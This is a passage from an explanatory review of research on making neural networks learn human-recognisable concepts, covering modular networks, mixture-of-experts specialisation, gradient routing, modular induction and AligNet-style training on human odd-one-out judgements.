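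A few extra units and modules helped training, but larger excesses hurt it. In tests with all-or-nothing modules, recovery got noticeably worse when the network had more than about eight times as many hidden units as the teacher, or more than about twice as many modules. This is a problem for everyday concepts, because nobody knows how many modules the world has. The hypernetworks also became less accurate when a new task combined more modules than any task in training. The theorem covers networks that fit the tasks perfectly, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

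There is also some dispute over whether hypernetworks count as modular. The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the weights they generate all come from a shared source, which violates the strict definition of modules as independent parts. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends the question of recovery to language models, giving sufficient conditions for recovering both the skills in a chain of reasoning and the way the model selects among them. Unlike a memorised pattern of reasoning, which is limited to the contexts in training, a recovered skill can be used wherever its prerequisites hold.

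### Coordinating modules by synchrony

Modules also have to exchange information, but Béna and Goodman found that too much exchange can erase their specialisation. Willems and colleagues tried to control the exchange with synchrony, an idea from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists think brain cells fire in step to signal that they are processing the same object, though others dispute this.

In their system, SyncNet, modules with separate weights compete for regions of an image. Each module has a content and also a phase, a direction that changes during the computation. The phases determine how strongly messages get through:

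information received by module *k* = (1/*M*) Σ *mⱼ* (*zⱼ* · *zₖ*), summed over all other modules *j*

Here *mⱼ* is the message from module *j*, *zⱼ* and *zₖ* are the phases, and *M* is the number of other modules. A message arrives at full strength if the phases match, not at all if they are at right angles, and with its sign reversed if they point in opposite directions. A final module gives the answer without direct access to the image.

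Willems and colleagues tested SyncNet on SQOOP. In the hardest version, each left-hand object appeared with only one right-hand object during training, so the system saw 36 of the 1,260 possible pairs. SyncNet answered 72.9% of questions about new pairs correctly, compared with about 68% for the next-best system and 50% for guessing. When each left-hand object had four partners in training, SyncNet reached 96.3%. In a different test, it scored 78.9% on questions that require comparing three objects, below the 87.6% scored by the best of the other systems, a convolutional network adjusted by the question.

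Synchrony was not essential. A version that chose messages by content instead of phase reached 72.5% accuracy on the hardest SQOOP test, and its difference from the phase-based version was well within the variation between runs. Willems and colleagues conclude that the stable division into modules matters more than how the modules communicate. When they gave all the modules the same weights, accuracy fell to 67.0%, although this also made the system smaller.

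Willems and colleagues also moved each module's region and phase to a different module after training, which reduced accuracy on SQOOP to chance. This suggests the modules had become different from one another, but not that one had learned "above" and another "left of". Each module had a learned preference for certain parts of the image, and SyncNet's accuracy also fell to chance when it was trained without these preferences. The modules may have divided the picture by area, which is useful but isn't how a person would divide the question. They acknowledge that their tests don't show what any module computes.

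### What do experts in language models specialise in?

Mixtures of experts would make language models easier to understand if each expert had a clear topic. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the designs that build transparency into a model, because people can trace which experts the router chooses. But people learn little from these choices unless they know what the experts do.

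Lasy and colleagues tested this on the language models gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts at a time, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64. For each expert, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They reasoned that if an expert had one topic, its features should all fall in one cluster. On average, each expert's features fell in 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

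Requiring all of an expert's features to fall in a single cluster is probably too strict. An expert on medicine might have features for anatomy, diseases and surgery, which could easily belong to different clusters. A comparison with chance is more useful. Twenty features spread at random over 50 equal clusters would occupy about 16.6, so the experts were more coherent than random collections but still covered a wide range. The descriptions also suggest a wide range, since one expert responded to both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

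Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for such mixtures. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with less interference, since the expert seldom has to process both at once. The penalty for uneven use may also contribute, because it encourages the router to spread each topic over many experts when a batch of training text covers only a few topics. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them separately.

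Earlier reports of specialised experts can still be right. Researchers have found experts that respond mainly to particular languages, and small groups that control whether a model refuses a dangerous request. These results show that an expert takes part in one job, but it may also have many others. Lasy and colleagues also cite work finding that routing became easier to interpret with many more experts, so some of the mixing probably comes from having more topics than experts.

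People can still describe a mixed expert by listing its topics. Lasy and colleagues used 45 features per expert to write such descriptions, then had another language model use them to predict when the router would choose the expert. The predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of common words. Always predicting that the router would choose the expert would score 0.26. The descriptions therefore capture some of the pattern in the router's choices but miss much of it. The method also relies on sparse autoencoders, whose features partly depend on the random seed. Even a good description would require finding human concepts inside the experts after training, because the division into experts doesn't follow those concepts.

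### Choosing which part learns what

If a router won't divide the work as people want, people can make the division themselves for the few concepts they care about. Alignment researchers call this selective modularity, and gradient routing is a way to achieve it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the example:

change in weight *w* = −*η* × mask(example, *w*) × ∂loss/∂*w*

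Here *η* sets the size of each training step. If the mask is 0, the example can't change that weight, although the network still uses the weight to process the example. For instance, to keep knowledge about viruses in one part of a language model, a designer would label some texts as about viruses and let them change only that part. Deleting that part after training should then remove the knowledge.

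Small experiments support the basic idea. In one, researchers trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and routed 0 to 4 through one half of its code and 5 to 9 through the other. A new decoder that received only the second half could redraw the digits from 5 to 9 but not the others. Other experiments removed chosen topics from small language models. The researchers also conjecture that only some examples need labels. They expect that once a part has learned a topic from labelled texts, it will also handle unlabelled texts on that topic, so training will put little pressure on other parts to learn it. If this holds for large models, it would greatly reduce labelling work.

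Gradient routing is still a form of concept supervision, because somebody has to decide which examples involve the concept. It determines where a network stores something, but what the network learns still depends on the data. It also separates examples more easily than features. In Pochinkov's images of red rectangles and blue circles, every rectangle is red, so no mask over whole images could send shape to one part of the network and colour to another.

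### Building a world model from small functions

Modular induction, another proposal from alignment research, is meant to produce a model of the world made of parts that people can recognise, without anyone supplying jobs, slots or labels. People could then find the part for "diamond", for example, and use it to state a goal. The proposal rests on the assumption that useful concepts compress descriptions of the world. Someone who knows what an oak tree is can describe a forest without specifying every leaf from scratch.

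The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A program could look for patterns that recur on the grid, store each one once, and replace every copy with a reference to it. Larger patterns could refer to smaller ones, forming a hierarchy of concepts. The best description is the shortest one that reproduces the whole grid. This may work for exact copies, but it can't find the concept "oak tree", because no two oaks have the same atoms in the same places.

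To cover inexact copies, the proposal replaces stored patterns with functions that generate examples. A function for oak leaves might produce an average leaf when it gets no input and increasingly unusual leaves when it gets longer inputs. The total cost to minimise is

cost = Σᵢ *K*(*Γᵢ* | *Γ*₀, …, *Γᵢ*₋₁) + ℓ, with *K*(*Γᵢ* | *Γ*₀, …, *Γᵢ*₋₁) < *θ* for every *i*

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program for function *Γᵢ*. The program can call any earlier function, and that function's code doesn't count toward the length. ℓ is the length of the input that makes the last function generate the entire world.

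Without the limit *θ*, the shortest description would generally be one large program that generates everything, because a single program can share code between all its parts. An earlier version of the proposal failed for this reason, producing the whole world as its only concept. The limit forces the description into small pieces that build on one another. It also resembles a human limitation, since people understand an aeroplane through intermediate ideas such as lift instead of tracking the air over every part of it. But nobody knows what value *θ* should have, and different values would probably produce different concepts.

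One function, or several working together, could also get around the limit by acting as a general-purpose computer that runs whatever program it receives as input. The limit doesn't apply to inputs, so the single large program would return as an input. Limiting the inputs as well might make it impossible to describe complicated parts of the world that don't break down into simpler pieces.

The proposal's author considers this version unlikely to work as it stands. It is entirely theoretical, requires a search that no computer could carry out, and covers only a world that doesn't change. The author is fairly optimistic that almost any method of this kind would find physical concepts like "diamond", but much less optimistic that it would find "friendship". This prediction is a form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, applied to a method that nobody has yet defined.

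## What can general human judgements add?

Concept bottleneck models need people to label every concept, while most disentanglement methods use no human judgements. An intermediate approach is to show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and train a model to give the same answers. Nobody has to name the concept behind an answer. These answers are human data but not concept supervision, because they don't specify whether a particular concept applies to a picture.

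### A fox, a starfish and a cat

In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

To get an answer from a model, researchers compute the similarity *S* of each pair of pictures, usually as the dot product of their representations. The more similar two pictures are, the more likely the third is to be the odd one out:

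P(starfish is odd) = exp(*S*_fox,cat) / [exp(*S*_fox,cat) + exp(*S*_fox,starfish) + exp(*S*_starfish,cat)]

Suppose a model describes each picture with two numbers, the first for how sandy its colours are and the second for how furry its subject is. The table shows what happens if training halves the first number and doubles the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
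| Starfish | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cat | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Distance from fox to starfish | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from fox to cat | 2 | 1 |
| Probability that the starfish is odd | 5% | 94% |

A single answer would usually move the model only slightly in this direction, but millions of answers add up. The change also affects pictures that nobody compared. For example, a sandy-coloured biscuit moves away from the fox just as the starfish does.

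People who chose "starfish" as the odd one out may have grouped the fox and cat as mammals, as furry things or as land animals, and we can't tell which from that answer alone. Other triplets can narrow this down. With a fox, a seal and a lizard, someone grouping mammals would choose the lizard, and someone grouping land animals would choose the seal.

### How AligNet works

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called AligNet. AligNet starts from THINGS, the dataset of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that Demircan and colleagues used as a test. The dataset covers 1,854 pictures of objects, which can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people judged less than half a per cent of them. People agree with one another only about two-thirds of the time, which limits how well any model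 can predict their choices.

The small number of pictures is a problem for training. Lampinen and Greff, who both worked on AligNet, explain that large vision models overfit if researchers fine-tune them directly on these choices, and forget many of their earlier skills. The team therefore left the image-and-text model SigLIP unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top of it, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, to minimise

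mismatch with human choices + *λ* ‖*W* − *w̄I*‖²

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *w̄* is the average of *W*'s diagonal entries. The penalty keeps *W* close to a simple change of scale, so pictures that were neighbours tend to remain neighbours.

One person's choice doesn't show how much other people would disagree, so the team used a statistical model of all the choices to estimate the probability of each of the three answers. They then trained the layer to match these probabilities. For instance, lemons, a red telephone box and a gazelle have no clear odd one out, so the layer should not learn to give any one answer a high probability. The layer raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. SigLIP with this layer became the "teacher".

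Muttenthaler and colleagues then applied the teacher to far more pictures, about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and grouped the resulting representations into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.

Finally, they trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities:

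loss = average of Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) + *λ* ‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

The sum is over the three answers, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* is the student's. *θ* denotes the student's weights, and *θ*₀ their values before this training. A student that picks the right picture too confidently can still reduce its loss. Some students had previously learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. This training could change all of their weights.

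### Gains at three levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of judgements, called Levels, from 473 people. It has three kinds of triplet, and five people judged each triplet. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as the majority, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would score 33%.

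| Pictures in the triplet | Before (%) | After (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three very different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| All from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The largest gains came on very different categories, where one image classifier had scored 36%, barely better than guessing, although it had learned to recognise 1,000 kinds of thing. Some student models now score above the human figure, but they don't necessarily understand the categories better than people do. The majority answer averages out individual quirks, so a model trained on average judgements can match it more often than a single person does.

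On pictures from one category, most models improved, but the best one stayed at 62.9%. Three random objects from THINGS rarely belong to the same narrow category, so these gains probably come mainly from what SigLIP had already learned. On the third kind of triplet, the best model had little room to improve.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured it as the entropy of the three probabilities:

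uncertainty = −Σ *q* log₂ *q*

The entropy is about 0.4 bits for the fox, starfish and cat in the earlier example, both before and after training. It would be about 1.6 bits if all three answers were equally likely. On very different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The teacher had learned from estimates of human uncertainty but not from response times, so this is a fairly independent check.

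### New categories and unfamiliar pictures

A more human-like arrangement of pictures should help a model learn new categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's representations, using one labelled picture per class. Across four models and ten collections of pictures, the more human-like arrangement improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. For one model, accuracy on a collection of pet pictures rose 2.7-fold.

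They also tested the models under distribution shift, where the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures. In one kind of test, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. All the models improved on all four datasets used for this kind of test. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ordinary photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

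The changes in the representations help to explain these gains. In one classifier, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and AligNet moved them closer to other animals. A classifier that learns "animal" from one picture of a lizard is then more likely to recognise a dog. This is evidence that a new classifier can rely on the concept in new situations, but not that the original model's own answers depended on it.

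Mahner and colleagues tested whether training on human judgements makes a model's dimensions more universal, and found that universality rose in eight of nine AligNet models. The training also improved predictions of human choices and of activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. The macaque result is the more independent one, because the human choices concerned pictures from THINGS, the source of the teacher's training data. It suggests that AligNet does more than teach models to do well at one psychological task.

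### Did the hierarchy appear by itself?

People sort things into narrow categories within broader ones, such as poodles within dogs and dogs within animals. After AligNet training, pictures from the same narrow category generally moved closer together, and pictures from different broad categories moved apart. Lampinen and Greff conclude that the method arranges pictures by human conceptual hierarchies "without being explicitly supervised to do so".

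This is true in that nobody labelled pictures "animal" for this training or gave the students a diagram of the hierarchy. But odd-one-out answers can specify a hierarchy piece by piece. If people pick the owl as the odd one out from a poodle, a golden retriever and an owl, the two dogs form a group. If they pick the truck from a poodle, an owl and a truck, the poodle and the owl belong to a larger group. Consistent answers to every possible triplet would be enough to reconstruct the whole tree.

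AligNet's design also supplies some of the hierarchy. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that their procedure embeds the global structure twice, in the clusters that determine which pictures appear together and in the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had also learned from millions of pictures with text, and ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

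The result therefore doesn't show that human hierarchies emerge without human guidance. The low scores on very different categories before AligNet's training suggest that ordinary training often fails to produce these hierarchies. AligNet shows that people can specify a hierarchy with little effort by making comparisons instead of writing it down.

### Whose judgements, and of what?

The choice of pictures determines which distinctions a model can learn from people's answers. From random triplets of objects, it mostly learns broad distinctions, such as between animals and tools. If every triplet showed three dogs, it would learn about features like size and coat. Because ImageNet contains so many kinds of dog and bird, Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped its classes into 717 broader ones for Levels and sampled those evenly. This was sensible, but it also involved deciding how much weight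 to give dogs.

The choice of participants matters too. Those who judged Levels were aged 18 to 50, spoke fluent English and were recruited through an online site. The team excluded 19 people who got more than a tenth of the check questions wrong. The check questions were triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed, so they mainly catch inattention, but they could also exclude people who see the pictures differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws that a model shouldn't always copy.

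### Similarity depends on context

Sometimes a person could reasonably give either of two answers. Among a red rectangle, a blue rectangle and a blue circle, the circle is the odd one out by shape and the red rectangle is the odd one out by colour. A model with one fixed set of distances always favours the same answer, whatever the purpose of the comparison.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let the similarity of two pictures depend on a third. Their example uses pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context chose the dog as the odd one out, grouping the other two as vehicles. People who saw the same pictures with a deer as context chose the canoe, grouping the dog with the horse.

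Their method computes

similarity of *i* and *j* in context *c* = *xᵢ*ᵀ *A_c* *xⱼ*

A small network calculates the matrix *A_c* from the context picture. Suppose the two numbers in each representation stand for "animal" and "vehicle", with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (1, 1.2). Without context, the cart's similarity is 1.2 with the canoe and 1 with the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the matrix for the deer picture doubles the weight of "animal" and halves that of "vehicle", the cart's similarity becomes 0.6 with the canoe and 2 with the dog, so the canoe is the odd one out.

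Adding context improved accuracy by up to 15%, for both ordinary and AligNet models. However, the data somewhat favour the version with context. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined these two with each unchosen picture to form triplets, and treated the central picture as context. A model that ignores the central picture therefore lacks part of the question that participants answered. Still, the study shows that fixed distances aren't enough to reproduce such judgements, even after AligNet training.

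### Concepts that pictures don't show

AligNet is trained on photographs of objects, which limits the concepts it can learn. A photograph of someone driving away in a neighbour's car can look the same whether or not the neighbour agreed. An image model gives identical pictures identical representations, so odd-one-out training on photographs alone can't teach it to tell the two cases apart. Photographs can show some harms, such as wounds, but they can't show most damage to a reputation.

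Written descriptions could supply the missing information. Suppose people compare three short stories, in which someone borrows a car with permission, takes a car without asking, or takes a bicycle without asking. Someone judging by consent would pick the first story as the odd one out, and someone judging by vehicle type would pick the third. To teach the concept of consent, someone would need to write many stories in which consent varies independently of everything else. The writer would have to know which concept the stories were meant to teach, even if nobody used the word "consent".

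Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that similar training might improve how language models organise concepts, but they tested only vision models. Garcia and Isik took a step towards social concepts by training video models on people's judgements of social similarity. Even if the method works for social scenes that people can see, it might not work for consent, which often depends on what happened earlier.

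### Teaching a language model the reasons

Matching people's choices doesn't guarantee that a model makes them for human-like reasons. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach the reasons as well, using language models that also accept images. They started from 66 dimensions, such as "metallic", that earlier researchers had extracted from the THINGS judgements. For each triplet, they removed one dimension *d* at a time and calculated

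importance of *d* = |P(human choice) − P(human choice without *d*)|

They took the dimension with the largest value as the reason for the choice, and a language model wrote an explanation based on it. They then trained three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model to give the explanation and then the answer. Agreement with human choices rose to 56–57% on about 454,000 new triplets. The table shows percentage accuracy on two general tests of answering questions about images.

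| Model size (parameters) | MMMU, before | MMMU, after | MMBench, before | MMBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 48.4 | 51.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| 8 billion | 50.7 | 54.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 30 billion | 53.2 | 57.6 | 87.4 | 83.9 |

E and colleagues describe the loss on MMBench as minor. It was negligible for the middle model, but the largest model made over a quarter more errors than before. The human judgements may not have caused either the gains or the losses, because about three-quarters of the training examples were ordinary image tasks, which the team added to preserve general skills.

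This method gives up the main advantage of odd-one-out judgements, because each explanation identifies the concept that matters in its triplet. That is concept supervision, although the concepts came from a calculation and no person had to label the triplets. The participants never gave their reasons, and the calculation selects a single dimension even if several contributed, so the model learns a plausible explanation that may not be the real one.

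### When the wrong model fits best

Predicting human choices well may also be weak evidence that a model represents objects as people do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with simulated participants. They fitted a linear layer on each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million THINGS judgements, much as Muttenthaler and colleagues did for the teacher. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial choices with as much random variation as real people's. Finally, they fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch and checked which predicted new ones best.

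The model that generated the choices should have won every time, but even with millions of triplets it won less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. The errors were systematic, with some models winning too often and others too rarely. Avitan and Golan trace them mainly to the linear layer, which can change a model's pattern of similarities so much that the original differences between models are hard to detect.

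The layer on AligNet's teacher contains about 1.3 million adjustable numbers. Its 61.7% accuracy therefore shows that SigLIP's features can predict people's choices after considerable reweighting, but not that SigLIP originally organised objects as people do. The warning doesn't undermine the students' gains on other tasks, but it does affect attempts to locate human concepts by finding the model that best predicts human choices. Even when Avitan and Golan tested the models on pictures not used for fitting, a model with the wrong features could still predict the choices best.
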